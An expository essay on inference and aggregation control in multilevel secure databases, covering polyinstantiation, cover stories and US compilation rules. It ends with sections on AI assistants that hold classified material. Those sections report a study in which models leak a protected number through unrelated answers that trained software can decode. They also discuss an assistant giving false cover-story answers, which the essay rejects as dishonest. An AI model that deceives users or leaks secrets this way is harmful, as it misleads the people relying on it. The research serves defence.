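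Some channels appear only once the database contains records. If there are few flights, a user may be able to guess which mission goes with which flight. If the flight and mission relations list their records in the same order, the user can match them line by line. When someone schedules a new flight, each relation gains a record, and a user who checks both relations before and after can pair the new records. DISSECT could not find such channels from the schema. Other researchers tried to detect inference from users' queries instead.

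### AERIE, Merlin and Genie

Hinke, by then at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, and Harry Delugach took a different approach in a model called AERIE, which stands for Activities, Entities and Relationships' Inference Effects. The designer first names the facts to protect, and the tool then searches for ways to infer them. Hinke and Delugach described seven classes of target at the 1992 IFIP WG 11.3 conference, with an example of each:

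| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| A thing | A site orders a part that fits only one type of radar, so it has that radar |
| An activity | An order includes equipment for digging, pushing and carrying, which suggests a construction project |
| A link between things | An organisation orders snow blades, so it operates where it snows |
| A link between activities | A tank's designer orders blades and a bucket, so the tank can push and dig |
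| A link between a thing and an activity | A fixture in the space shuttle's payload bay supports intelligence gathering |
| A link between links | A list shows grades by student number, but in order of surname |
| A rule | A credit card company approves every charge for food, because the customer has already eaten it |

Few of these would appear as two paths through a schema. AERIE therefore adds general and specialist knowledge, stored as networks of concepts. In the construction example, this knowledge includes the facts that construction projects involve digging, carrying or pushing, that buckets are for digging and loaders for carrying or pushing, and that a backhoe has both a bucket and a loader. The tool could then infer from a Bridgeport, California, order for a backhoe that there is a construction project in Bridgeport.

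It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough. A construction project also has a cost, a location and employees, but so does a sports event or a newspaper. Hinke and Delugach considered accepting a conclusion when half of its components were present, but found that under this rule such things would also pass as construction projects. They decided that only the digging, carrying and pushing set a construction project apart. Even then, the conclusion could be wrong, because a dealer might have ordered the backhoe to sell it.

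In 1992 this tool was still a design, and the prototype the group later built, Merlin, did considerably less. Merlin searched a schema for second paths by following functional dependencies, using an algorithm adapted from a test of whether a relation can be split into smaller ones without losing information. According to Ashby and colleagues, it could find a second path between two columns and sort such paths by their labels, but it missed real inferences. For example, if a consultant visits two sites, the consultant does not determine the site, so a search that follows only functional dependencies would stop there. A LOW user could still follow both possibilities and narrow the client down to two.

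The group also needed data to test such tools on, so it built a program called Genie to generate it. Genie uses rules to simulate the activities of a small imaginary world, so that the records fit together and contain inferences for a detection tool to find. The group planned to expand these databases to a realistic size. Ashby and colleagues report no detection rates. Such artificial data lets researchers count how many planted inferences a tool misses, but is less useful for finding inferences that nobody thought to plant.

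### Where the search breaks down

Upgrading works only if the organisation controls the information. If a public register shows who owns each site, making SITES HIGH inconveniences the firm's staff without hiding the client. Ashby and colleagues add that law or national policy sometimes requires an organisation to publish data. The firm could still raise STAFFING or VISITS, but if those are public knowledge too, no label in the database will break the path. SRI's researchers warned in their IFIP WG 11.3 paper that a security manager may classify something generally known and believe that this protects something else.

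Binns later pointed out that an upgrade can open what looks like a new channel. Suppose the firm makes VISITS HIGH and leaves consultants' hotel bookings LOW. The bookings did not matter while anyone could look up the visits, but now LOW users can use them to work out HIGH information. The SRI group therefore wanted designers to run DISSECT again after every repair. This process must end, because each repair raises at least one of a finite number of labels, but it could leave most of the schema HIGH. Chen reports that removing channels at the design stage often leaves data classified higher than necessary and makes less of it available.

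A person must also judge whether two paths mean the same thing. Suppose another LOW relation lists the companies that each consultant used to work for, and some of those companies are now clients. This creates a LOW path from project to consultant to former employer, which can again link a project to a client. But the path shows where the staff used to work and gives little indication of who is paying for the project. DISSECT leaves this judgement to its user, and Binns wanted people to be able to overrule the analysis when it did not reflect their intentions. Wrongly dismissing a path leaves the channel open, but closing every path to be safe denies LOW users data for no benefit.

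All these tools need a schema, which a collection of documents does not have. The consulting firm might keep the same information in a staffing email, a travel calendar and a list of client premises. No foreign keys or declared types connect them, and no label marks the link between project and client as HIGH. Before looking for a second path, someone would have to extract the people, projects, places and links from the text and decide which names refer to the same thing. They would also have to repeat the analysis more often than with a schema, because any new document can introduce a new kind of link.

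## When a collection is more sensitive than its items

DISSECT and similar tools close an inference channel by taking some data away from LOW users. An organisation has an aggregation problem when it wants LOW users to keep access to every item and objects only to their having certain items together.

Denning, Akl and colleagues (1987), in *Views for Multilevel Database Security*, divided these problems into two kinds, which later writers call data association and cardinal aggregation. In data association, the sensitive part is a link between different items, such as the sender and the receiver of a message. In cardinal aggregation, the sensitivity comes from how many items of one kind a person sees. An insurance agent, for example, may look up the value of any policy, but only up to a certain number of policies. By 1996, according to Ashby and colleagues, designers could handle data association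 with ordinary labels, but nobody had found a general remedy for cardinal aggregation.

### Data association

The standard remedy, as in the personnel database, is to store the link separately and label it HIGH. With three employees, the relations might contain these records:

| EMPLOYEES (LOW) | SALARIES (LOW) | EMP-SALARIES (HIGH) |
|---|---|---|
| 101, Ahmed | S1, $48,000 | 101, S3 |
| 102, Baker | S2, $61,000 | 102, S1 |
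| 103, Costa | S3, $75,000 | 103, S2 |

The names and salaries can be paired in six ways, and LOW users can't tell from their lists which is correct. A HIGH user looks up employee 101 in EMP-SALARIES, finds salary number S3, and learns that Ahmed earns $75,000. Any query that matches names to salaries has to use the HIGH relation, so the least upper bound of its sources' labels is HIGH. The database therefore labels the answer correctly without a special rule for aggregates. LOW users can still look up an address or calculate the average salary.

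The LOW lists must not reveal the link in some other way. Teresa Lunt warned in 1989 that they would if each employee were on the same line as the matching salary. In the volume that Burns edited, Yazun Al-Eifan and T. Y. Lin proposed a measure of how far a list departs from its original order. On this measure, five records score 2.025 in their original order and 0 in the order 4, 5, 1, 2, 3. But the new order is just the old one cut in two, with the two parts swapped. Someone who suspected this and knew one colleague's salary could find the cut and match every line.

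Hiding only part of the link may not be enough either. Denning and colleagues describe a database in which one relation lists flights, another lists items and their weights, and a third records which items are on which flight, with their quantity and total weight. The link between flights and items is more sensitive than the rest. If the designer hides only the item numbers in the third relation, a LOW user can still see, for example, that a flight is carrying 20 units of something with a total weight of 640 kg. Each unit must weigh 32 kg, so the user can look for an item of that weight in the list. Denning and colleagues therefore raise the label of the whole third relation.

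Before choosing this remedy, the designer has to know whether the secret is the value or the link. Lunt reports that Gary Smith raised this at the 1989 workshop. The number 17.3 is not secret, but it may become so as the yield of a particular weapon. Smith also said that most systems then being designed did not distinguish secret values from secret links. Suppose an agency says that its employees' skills are secret. A HIGH linking relation is enough to hide who has which skill, but the list of skills must also be HIGH if the agency wants to hide that anyone on its staff speaks a certain language.

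Sometimes a designer cannot hide the link between two items without also hiding facts that LOW users need. Suppose a ship's longitude and latitude are each LOW, but its full position is HIGH. If LOW users can look up both coordinates by the ship's name, they can combine them into the position. If the designer hides the names in the longitude relation, LOW users can no longer tell which ship a longitude belongs to, which they were supposed to know. For such cases, Denning and colleagues would keep the whole position HIGH and release parts of it under a rule. Somebody would first have to prove that the released part reveals little enough about the whole. A proof about one release may not cover the next, since a user who receives the longitude today and the latitude tomorrow has the position.

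### Lin's method for several sensitive sets

A link can also involve more than two items. In another example from Denning and colleagues, Smith is a cartographer, Jones is a driver and Davis is an explosives expert. Knowing that all three work on a project called Special Deliveries may reveal the project's purpose. Denning and colleagues raise the labels of all three assignments and leave other assignments as they are. Raising only one label would also hide the full team from LOW users, but seeing just the driver and the explosives expert might still suggest the purpose.

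Lin developed a method for choosing which items to restrict when there are several such sets. As Ashby and colleagues describe it, Lin compares the real classification of a set with the least upper bound of its items' labels, and an aggregation problem exists if the two differ. The set may be more sensitive than its items, as with the project team, or less sensitive, as an average salary may be. A simple aggregate is a set that is more sensitive than its items and contains no smaller set with the same property. Restricting any one item is therefore enough, because the remaining items are no more sensitive together than they are separately.

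In the survey's example, the owner of the data has identified four simple aggregates:

| Sensitive set | Contains A | Contains F |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | no |
| A, C, F | yes | yes |
| D, F, Y, Z | no | yes |
| E, F, G, H | no | yes |

If A and F are HIGH, a LOW user cannot assemble any of the four sets, and the other eight items can stay LOW. Ashby and colleagues note that C would work as well as A. So would B, because restricting F already blocks the other three sets. No single item is enough, since the top set shares no items with the bottom two. The owner can therefore restrict F and whichever of A, B and C is least useful to LOW users.

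The owner could also do the reverse, keeping A and F LOW and restricting the other eight. This withholds far more data but may make sense if A and F are the items everybody needs.

Finding the smallest group of items to restrict is the hitting set problem that Su and Ozsoyoglu used in their proof, so the search can become very slow as the list grows. Producing the list may be harder in practice. Lin's method starts from sets that the owner already knows to be sensitive. Ashby and colleagues offer no procedure for finding these sets, because an owner can define an aggregate in almost any way to protect almost any fact. Like any other upgrade, the method fails if LOW users can get the restricted items elsewhere.

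Lunt argued in 1989 that many supposed aggregation problems are mislabelled. When a specific relationship is sensitive, the designer can store it as an item and label it accordingly. The lists of names and salaries are then no more sensitive together than apart, because the secret is which salary belongs to which name. Sushil Jajodia makes a similar point in the Burns volume, where data association has its own definition because the combination of the two lists is not itself sensitive.

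This argument works well for salaries, flights and project teams, but it gives a designer nothing to label in a telephone book, where each entry is harmless and no particular link between entries is secret.

### Cardinal aggregation

A sensible limit on the number of items depends on what the collection could reveal. An intelligence agency's telephone book might reveal the agency's size, the staffing of one office, or, as Ashby and colleagues point out, which employees have special roles or skills. If the agency wants to hide the size of one office, a dozen entries from that office may be too many, while 500 from elsewhere may be harmless.

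If the agency wants to hide its total size, even a small sample of entries may be enough to reveal it. Suppose the agency gives its staff consecutive extension numbers starting from 1. In a random sample of 20 entries, the highest number will on average be about 95 per cent of the total. A rule that limited users to 300 entries would then do very little to hide the total.

The US Army's troop list raises the same difficulty. Each organisation's entry is unclassified, even if its mission is classified, but the whole list is classified. Ashby and colleagues, drawing on a paper by Smith, report that it is hard to get anyone to say how many organisations a list may contain before it becomes classified. If the secret is the Army's fighting capability, a list of combat units would reveal it, because information about what each type of unit can do is unclassified and available elsewhere. A list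 of support units might be safer even if it were much longer, but the communications units on it could also indicate the size and type of the forces they serve.

A third example is a communications network, where a report that one circuit is out of service is not sensitive but a list of all current outages is. The list could show an attacker that the network temporarily depends on a single circuit. Ashby and colleagues say that knowing about only one or two outages would not allow an effective attack, but this must depend on the network. If only three routes connect two sites, an attacker who knows that two are out knows which one to attack.

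Identifying the protected fact does not always settle how many records a user may see. The survey's imaginary technology company lets LOW users see any employee's degree and subject, but classifies the full collection because it could reveal which critical technologies the company works on. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the limit should be all employees on a project, ten employees, or ten per cent of the staff. The records of three specialists in a rare branch of physics could reveal more about the company's work than those of a hundred accountants, so a limit based on numbers alone will be too strict for some groups and too loose for others.

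How a total should be classified depends on which fact is being protected. According to the summary in the Burns volume, Victoria Ashby reported at the 1991 workshop that some Army systems treated more than five records together as secret, along with any sum or average taken over more than five. Denning and colleagues would release the total weight of a flight's cargo at a lower level than the separate weights only if the flight carried more than ten items. The cargo rule restricts totals over few items because it protects the weight of a single item, which is harder to work out from a total over many. The Army rule restricts totals over many records, presumably because they would reveal something about the forces as a whole.

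Some workshop participants objected that the Army's real secret was whatever someone could infer from the records, rather than any set of more than five of them. In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) likewise argued that owners should be able to specify which secrets they want to protect from too much disclosure.

### Limiting how much each person can read

Even a sensible limit is hard to enforce. The workshop participants suggested preventing LOW users from including more than five records in a calculation, or allowing them only queries prepared in advance. But a user can get around the five-record limit by making a second query.

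Another approach is to divide the data among users. In an example from Ashby and colleagues, a database contains 1,000 items, and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The administrator divides the items into ten blocks of 100 and gives each user access to three blocks. No user can then read more than 300 items, however many queries they make.

Two users with no blocks in common can pool 600 items. Even if they share two blocks, they can pool 400, which is still over the limit. Four users can pool the whole database. The only way to keep every pair of users within the limit is to give everybody the same three blocks, and then no LOW user can read the other 700 items.

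The scheme also interferes with ordinary work. A user who needs two items chosen at random has about a 9 per cent chance of being allowed to read both. If the items are telephone entries, most users will regularly need numbers they cannot look up. The administrator has to keep adjusting the blocks as the database changes. If each block grows from 100 items to 110, every user can read 330, which exceeds the limit.

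In a multilevel database, the designer can instead make 700 of the items HIGH. Pooling no longer helps LOW users, who have only 300 items between them, but they also lose access to 700 items that are individually harmless. Lin's approach cannot reduce this number, because any 301 items form a sensitive set, and the only way to break every such set is to leave no more than 300 items LOW.

Wilson proposed in 1988 that designers label prepared queries by how much they return. A query that looks up one employee's number could be LOW, while a query that lists a whole department could be HIGH. This gives a cleared user's results the right label, which a least upper bound would not do. But a LOW user could still run the small query repeatedly. Users who write their own queries could also avoid the labels, so the system would have to treat their results as HIGH until somebody reviewed them. Ashby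 and colleagues add that labelling a query HIGH may itself reveal that the collection is sensitive.

Denning and colleagues preferred to make the whole telephone book HIGH and release single entries to LOW users on request, roughly as a switchboard does. An operator gives out one number at a time, can check that the caller at least knows the employee's name and where they work, and may notice if somebody keeps calling. This method suits a small number of requests. Thousands a day would require either many operators or an automatic system, which could prevent slow collection only by counting what each user has already received. Denning and colleagues also proposed limits that apply to users collectively as well as individually, which would in principle address users pooling their entries.

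Ashby and colleagues cite Catherine Meadows for the view that cardinal aggregation rules are fundamentally unsound, and are not surprised that nobody has an effective way to enforce them. The rule certainly conflicts with the labels, because a system that checks one LOW entry at a time will let a LOW user read all 1,000.

Organisations adopt such rules anyway because making every item HIGH would get in the way of their work. Engineers have to discuss a broken circuit with contractors who may have no clearance, and Army units have to deal with suppliers. According to Ashby and colleagues, most cardinal aggregation rules come from this need to work with outside organisations that handle mainly unclassified information.

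A cardinal rule can therefore be worth having even if a determined person could get around it. It may stop an employee from taking home a complete telephone book, and it makes large-scale collection slower and easier to notice. This protection is weaker if the person can use software to make the requests. An organisation that needs to keep a fact secret should identify the items that reveal it and restrict those, as it would for any other inference channel.

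### The Brewer–Nash rule

The Chinese Wall policy, which D. F. Brewer and M. J. Nash described in 1989, resembles aggregation because it depends on which files a person has already read. It bars market analysts with inside knowledge of one company from advising its competitors. An analyst who has read one oil company's confidential files may still read a bank's files, but not those of a rival oil company.

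Ashby and colleagues explain that this is an access rule, not an aggregation rule. Each oil company's file is already confidential, and the policy does not assign the pair a higher sensitivity. It exists because an analyst who knows one client's plans could use them to help a rival. The first file alone creates that conflict, so the rule applies even if the analyst learns nothing new from combining the two.

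Ashby and colleagues compare the rule to a system with a separate compartment for each competitor, where a user may have clearance for only one compartment and chooses it by opening a first file. A cardinal aggregation rule has no compartments. Every telephone entry is open to the user at the start, and the entry that takes the collection over the limit may be no different from the rest.

Both kinds of rule require the system to keep a record of what each person has read, but Brewer and Nash's rule is easier to apply. It requires only a list of which companies compete and a record of which company's files the analyst has opened, whereas a rule for the telephone book needs a defensible limit and a way to deal with people who share what they find.

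### Compilation in US law and practice

American rules on classified information call this kind of collection a "compilation." Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not. That association or relationship must meet the usual standards for classification.

To classify a telephone book under the order, an official has to identify something that the book reveals and the separate entries do not. The order does not set a number of items, so its approach is close to the view that the protected fact matters more than the count. The clause is easiest to apply to a report or a list, which an official can read and mark before anyone distributes it. It is harder to apply to an assistant that assembles a different collection for every question, especially if the software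 labels each answer by the least upper bound of its sources.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, issued a notice on AI in March 2026. The notice prohibits agency staff from entering classified or controlled unclassified information into AI systems connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments without the required approval or protection (ISOO, 2026). ISOO also tells agencies to involve their information officers and classification staff when deciding what a system may handle.

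ISOO's notice does not mention compilation. It requires AI systems to comply with Executive Order 13526, so the order's compilation clause still applies, but it gives agencies no guidance on recognising a classified compilation in a system's output. The notice's specific prohibition covers what people enter into a system. An employee who entered 500 ordinary unclassified documents would not break that prohibition, even if the answer revealed a relationship that the government would classify.

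The same issue arises when governments release documents to the public. Under the mosaic theory, an agency may withhold a record that looks harmless because somebody could combine it with others to reveal a secret. In a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, the legal scholar David Pozen accepted the basic idea but objected that agencies had used it in ways that nobody could disprove. Almost any record might reveal something when combined with others, and an agency can say that explaining further would reveal the secret. Pozen wanted courts to examine such claims more closely.

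AI has given agencies a new reason to make the argument. Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Simmons argues that AI can combine unrelated details from many releases and reveal sensitive information about law enforcement. Requesters do not have to explain why they want a record, so they can make a series of requests and combine the results. A per-person limit, like the limit of three blocks, would be even weaker here than in a closed database, because different people can make the requests and publish what they receive. Simmons recommends that agencies use AI tools to assess the risk before they release the information.

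*AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) makes a similar case about intelligence documents. Klein, a former chair of the US government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, expects that foreign governments could use language models to search for secrets across many released documents. Most of the guesses might be wrong, but analysts could check the promising ones, and a few correct guesses would make the effort worthwhile. Klein also points out that better models will later be able to search material released now. This is a forecast, and it does not measure how often a model would succeed.

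Klein nevertheless calls it "deeply misguided" to respond by sharply reducing what the government releases, because this would damage public trust too much. One possible compromise is to release politically important information but not technical detail, as William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, proposed. Klein doubts that this would last, because officials would be tempted to count doubtful cases as technical detail. Klein would rather have agencies test planned releases by checking whether language models can infer secrets from them. The results would give a judge or an oversight body some evidence to examine when assessing a claim about a mosaic, although one model's failure would not prove that a future model would also fail.

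Withdrawing a whole series of public documents can remove a safeguard, whatever the agency's reason. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the independent office that reviews new US weapons and military programs had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that one of the office's most important functions is to be open about whether major weapons are safe and effective. They wrote that its annual public reports help ensure critical faults are fixed before service members are harmed or killed.

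Readers of those reports may need the kind of collection that a compilation rule would restrict. One report can show that a weapon has a fault, but readers need several years of reports to see whether the military has repaired it. Taking down the series makes repairs harder for the public to track, while a foreign government that has already saved the reports can still combine them.

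## Polyinstantiation, cover stories and what a refusal reveals

A database that hides a record can still reveal that the record exists. Suppose a multilevel database lists starships, and each ship's name is the key to its record. A HIGH user has entered a secret ship called Enterprise. A LOW user, who cannot see that record, tries to add a new ship with the same name. An ordinary database would refuse, because two records cannot have the same key. Since the LOW user can see no other Enterprise, they can infer from the refusal that a HIGH record exists. If the database overwrote the HIGH record instead, it would keep the secret but lose the HIGH user's data.

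A single refusal reveals only that a key is in use. But Jajodia and Sandhu (1991), in *Toward a Multilevel Secure Relational Data Model*, point out that hostile software can turn refusals into a covert channel. A program at HIGH adds a record to send a 1 or deletes it to send a 0, and a program at LOW reads the bit by trying to add a record with the same key. Better programming cannot remove this channel, because it follows from the rule that keys are unique.

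### Keeping both records

Polyinstantiation means storing several records with the same apparent key at different levels. The database treats the level as part of the key:

| Ship | Objective | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | exploration | Talos | LOW |
| Enterprise | spying | Rigel | HIGH |

The full keys are now "Enterprise, LOW" and "Enterprise, HIGH", so they no longer clash. LOW users see only the LOW record, and HIGH users see both.

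If the LOW record was there first, the database can refuse to add a HIGH ship called Enterprise without revealing anything, because HIGH users are already allowed to see the LOW one. The user can then pick another name. Jajodia and Sandhu therefore call polyinstantiation optional in this case, but required when the HIGH record was there first.

Refusing is less satisfactory if the LOW Enterprise itself acquires a secret destination, because the HIGH user needs somewhere to record it. Overwriting the LOW destination would put HIGH data where LOW users can read it. Raising its label would make it disappear from their view, which they could notice. Labels on single values deal with this case well:

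| Ship | Objective | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (LOW) | exploration (LOW) | Talos (LOW) |
| Enterprise (LOW) | exploration (LOW) | Rigel (HIGH) |

HIGH users can see that both records concern the ship LOW users know about, and that only the destination is secret. If the database labels whole records, the bottom one is labeled HIGH, and nothing shows which part is sensitive. Yet *Polyinstantiation Issues in Multilevel Secure Database Management Systems* (Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996), a companion volume to the survey by Ashby and colleagues, reports that every multilevel product the US government had evaluated by 1996 labeled whole records.

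Labels on single values also determine what happens when LOW data changes. If a LOW user changes the objective to mining, the database changes it in both records, because the bottom record uses the LOW value. A HIGH user who wants the objective to stay exploration has to enter it as a separate HIGH value. With whole-record labels, the HIGH copy can go out of date. One US military air transport system avoided this by leaving repeated values blank in the HIGH record and filling them in from the LOW record whenever a HIGH user viewed the HIGH record.

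Jajodia and Sandhu give four rules that every multilevel relation should follow:

1. No part of a key may be blank, and all parts of it must have the same label. The label of every other value in the record must dominate the key's label, so that nobody sees a destination without the ship it belongs to.
2. A blank has the same label as the key. If one record has a blank where another has a value, and they are otherwise identical, the database drops the record with the blank.
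3. The view at each level comes from filtering the data above it. Users see the values they are cleared for and blanks in place of the rest.
4. For a given key, each column may hold at most one value at each level.

Written as a functional dependency, rule 4 is (key, label of key, label of value) → value. It allows the Enterprise to have a LOW destination of Talos and a HIGH destination of Rigel, but not two HIGH destinations.

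SeaView, the SRI prototype whose designers coined the word "polyinstantiation", originally had a further rule that required the database to store every combination of the values entered at different levels. If a HIGH user recorded that the Enterprise was really spying at Rigel, the database also stored records of it exploring Rigel and spying at Talos. If users at each of four levels entered a different objective and destination, a top secret user would see 4 × 4 = 16 missions instead of the four that had been entered. Jajodia and Sandhu dropped this rule.

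### One ship or two

Even a database that follows all four rules can be hard to interpret. When the two Enterprise names have different labels, Jajodia and Sandhu take them to be two ships that happen to share a name. But Blaustein and colleagues point out that the LOW record could also be a cover story for a single secret ship, and that nothing in the relation shows which reading is right. Mistakes make this worse, as in their example of a database with whole-record labels:

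| Ship | Objective | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | spying | Talos | top secret |
| Enterprise | exploration | Rigel | secret |
| Enterprise | exploration | Talos | unclassified |
| Defiant | repair | Talos | secret |
| Defiant | (blank) | Talos | unclassified |

An operator learned that the Enterprise was going on a secret spying mission, but entered this at top secret by mistake. Another operator correctly entered the mission's destination, Rigel, at secret. A remote outpost named a new supply ship Defiant without knowing that a secret military ship already had that name. Talos then came under attack, and someone had to find out which ships were nearby. Four of the five records gave Talos as the destination, but only the two ships called Defiant were nearby. The Enterprise was going to Rigel to spy, but no single record contained both its destination and its purpose.

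One common policy is to believe the record with the highest label. In 1991 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command was building a system that followed this policy, according to the workshop summary in the volume Burns edited. Here the policy would wrongly place the Enterprise at Talos, because the mistake is in the top secret record, and it would leave out the supply ship.

Sandhu and Jajodia (1992), in *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, proposed allowing duplicates only when a HIGH user deliberately requests one with a separate command. Each ship could then have at most one record per level, and a LOW value that differed from the HIGH one would be a cover story. *Cover Story Management* (2014) calls polyinstantiation an ambiguous technique and proposes a new way to represent cover stories.

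### Ways to avoid duplicates

Once a LOW user tries to enter a conflicting record, Sandhu and Jajodia argue, it is too late to prevent a duplicate safely. The organisation has to give up some secrecy, some integrity or some service to its users. It can avoid this only by taking precautions earlier:

| Precaution | What LOW users can learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the LOW value "restricted" | A HIGH value exists or soon will | HIGH users have to log in at LOW first |
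| Reserve different names for LOW and HIGH ships | Which names are reserved | A HIGH ship's name gives away its level wherever it appears |
| Make every ship's name LOW | Every ship in the relation exists | Secret ships need a relation of their own |
| Have a cleared person add every new ship | A name they wanted is taken | Staff have to check each request |

To use the "restricted" marker, someone with HIGH clearance logs in at LOW and replaces the Enterprise's destination with the marker. Ordinary LOW users can then no longer change that value. The same person logs in at HIGH and enters Rigel as the destination. LOW users can tell that the ship has a classified destination, but only because a person decided to let them know. Hostile software could send messages this way only by influencing decisions about real ships, which is much harder than adding and deleting records.

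Reserving names works because the rule doesn't depend on the HIGH data. Suppose the names of LOW ships must begin with a letter from A to E. If a LOW user tries to add a ship called Voyager, the database refuses whether or not a HIGH ship already has that name, so the refusal reveals nothing about the HIGH data.

SWORD, a British research project, let users add records to a relation only at the relation's lowest level, but they could give a value a higher label than their own. If a LOW user added a ship and labelled its name HIGH, LOW users could no longer see every name, so any ship they added might clash with a hidden one. SWORD therefore stopped them from adding more, and since nobody else was allowed to add ships, the relation could never gain another. To avoid this, its designer had to keep all the names at the lowest level, so the relation could not hide a ship's existence.

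Buyers of commercial systems had fewer options. Blaustein and colleagues report that the Informix and Sybase products always allowed duplicates and had no special tools for clearing them up. In one of its two modes, Trusted Oracle let designers choose whether to allow duplicates in each relation, but preventing them meant accepting the covert channel.

### How cover stories fail

A "restricted" marker reveals that something is hidden, and sometimes even that is too much to reveal. *Inference and Cover Stories* (Binns, 1992) gives the example of a plane carrying weapons. If the cargo column is blank, a LOW user may get curious and try to find out what is on board. A cover story replaces the blank with something plausible, such as food. A cover story can also be true but vague, so that LOW users see "equipment" and cleared users see "electronic equipment".

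A cover story has to agree with what people can see. In an example from Blaustein and colleagues, a flight carries the wreckage of an alien spacecraft, which is listed in the LOW record as wreckage from a weather balloon. Ground staff may learn the cargo's size and weight and watch it being loaded, so the story is unlikely to convince them if the wreckage has to be lifted by crane.

Other LOW data can also contradict a cover story. In one of Binns's examples, the LOW cover story is that a flight is taking medical supplies to Europe, when it is really on a reconnaissance mission. Other LOW relations list the flight's pilot, the pilot's organisation and the type of mission that organisation carries out, which is reconnaissance. Garvey and Lunt described this kind of failure in 1991 and, Binns reports, recommended adding more cover stories to block such inferences. For instance, the database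 could list a false organisation for the pilot. But the pilot's colleagues would know it was false, and any other record that mentioned the pilot would have to match.

A cover story can also create an inference channel. Suppose organisation XYZ's specialty, the Russian language, is classified HIGH. Its LOW record gives the specialty as "language" and includes XYZ's real telephone number. A LOW user can look up the number in the telephone book, find that it belongs to Smith, and see in a list of qualifications that Smith's specialty is Russian. Without the LOW record, nothing at LOW would have connected XYZ with the number.

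Binns tests for this problem with a form of secondary path analysis. For each true value in a cover story, the designer checks whether a LOW path leads from it back to the hidden fact. If one does, as with the telephone number, that value needs its own cover story. But a false number may make users doubt the rest of the record, and anyone who needs to call XYZ cannot use it. If a cover story passes the test, its own true values do not lead back to the hidden fact, but other LOW data may still contradict the story or reveal other secrets.

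In an earlier paper in the Burns volume, Binns considers what would happen if the LOW record gave XYZ's specialty as "maintenance". A user who traced the number to Smith would probably work out the real specialty and realise that XYZ thought it worth hiding, so leaving the specialty blank might be safer.

Cover stories are most attractive where the organisation cannot restrict the facts that people reason from. Hinke and Delugach, in their 1992 IFIP conference paper, described them as noise in the inference channel, especially useful when the revealing facts are widely known. At the 1991 workshop, Garvey suggested using abduction, the same kind of reasoning used to find channels, to plan data that would lead LOW users to a wrong but harmless conclusion. But users who know the revealing facts are also the most likely to notice that the story does not fit.

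### When an assistant can see more than its user

Suppose an air force gives an assistant both LOW and HIGH documents and tells it to keep HIGH information from LOW users. A LOW user asks for a flight's destination, which is HIGH. The assistant can refuse to answer, leave the destination out or give a false one.

If the assistant refuses only when a destination is secret, the refusal reveals that there is a secret, as it did with the Enterprise. A user who asks about one airfield at a time can learn much more. If there are eight possible destinations, and the assistant truthfully says no to seven and declines to comment on the eighth, it has revealed the destination. The assistant could refuse all questions about destinations, secret or not, which would work like the reserved names. But LOW users would then lose information they are allowed to have. They would probably look it up in the flight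 records, where the few flights with no destination would stand out.

The assistant can also answer from the LOW documents alone. It might give the flight's departure time and say that the documents open to this user do not list a destination. That answer is true and reveals about as much as a blank in a LOW record. It would be false to say that the flight has no destination yet.

Omissions are easier to miss in a list or a total. A user who asks for this week's flights to Rigel and receives three will assume there are only three, even if a fourth is secret. The assistant can avoid misleading anyone by saying that the list covers only records the user may read. It has to say this every time, because a warning that appeared only on incomplete lists would reveal which lists were incomplete.

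A false answer hides the secret's existence best, as long as users believe it. But the assistant would have to tell every LOW user the same story and keep it consistent with every LOW document, including ones written later. One accurate detail, like XYZ's telephone number, could expose the story as false.

A false answer is dishonest even when it keeps the secret, because the user relies on the reply and has not agreed to be deceived. A loader who is told that crates of ammunition contain medical supplies may handle them dangerously. Once users learn that the assistant sometimes lies, they also have reason to doubt its true answers.

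Military organisations use cover stories anyway, and some may well be justified. An organisation that wants one can write it into a LOW document and take responsibility for it. An assistant with access only to LOW documents can then truthfully say that the flight schedule lists medical supplies. If the assistant also has the HIGH manifest and tells the user that the plane is carrying medical supplies, it is lying. Blaustein and colleagues drew a similar distinction for databases, describing methods that let users see where data is restricted as attempts at a more "honest" database.

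### Traces in harmless answers

An assistant that correctly refuses to disclose a secret may still reveal it through its other answers. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number to protect and then made ordinary, unrelated requests. None disclosed the number when asked directly, but software the researchers trained on each model's answers could often recover it from harmless text.

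In the best cases, they recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered complete four-digit numbers 82 per cent of the time from Claude Opus 4.6, whereas a random guess would be right once in 10,000. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, revealed nothing measurable about numbers of four digits or more.

The researchers attribute this to the model avoiding the number it has to protect, which slightly changes its other answers. Other numbers in the same input, which the models were not told to protect, could not be recovered. The HIGH value therefore affects answers that LOW users may read, which the Basic Security Principle forbids.

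Stronger secrecy instructions can make the problem worse. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits recovered rose from about 5 per cent under a brief instruction to 64 per cent under a long, emphatic one. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely whatever the wording.

These results do not mean that an ordinary user could read a secret destination from one reply. The attacker has to know which model is in use and how long the secret number is, and has to question the model many times in advance. Fairoze and colleagues did not test secrets in free text, such as a sentence in a report. They did test whether Claude Opus 4.6's answers to routine tasks showed that particular personal facts, such as a health condition, were in its input. Their software flagged 64 per cent of the facts that were in the input and about 32 per cent of those that were not. This is better than chance, but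 the test covered only one user's profile.

### Keeping HIGH documents out of the input

An assistant that never receives the HIGH documents cannot leave traces of them in its answers. Some multilevel databases similarly stored each level in a separate database and kept LOW software from reading the HIGH ones. Permission-filtered retrieval does this for documents, as long as the filter runs before any text reaches the model and no HIGH text gets in by another route, such as notes saved from a cleared user's conversation. The assistant can then truthfully say that it found no destination. It needs no instruction to keep secrets, although it may still reach a HIGH conclusion by combining LOW documents.

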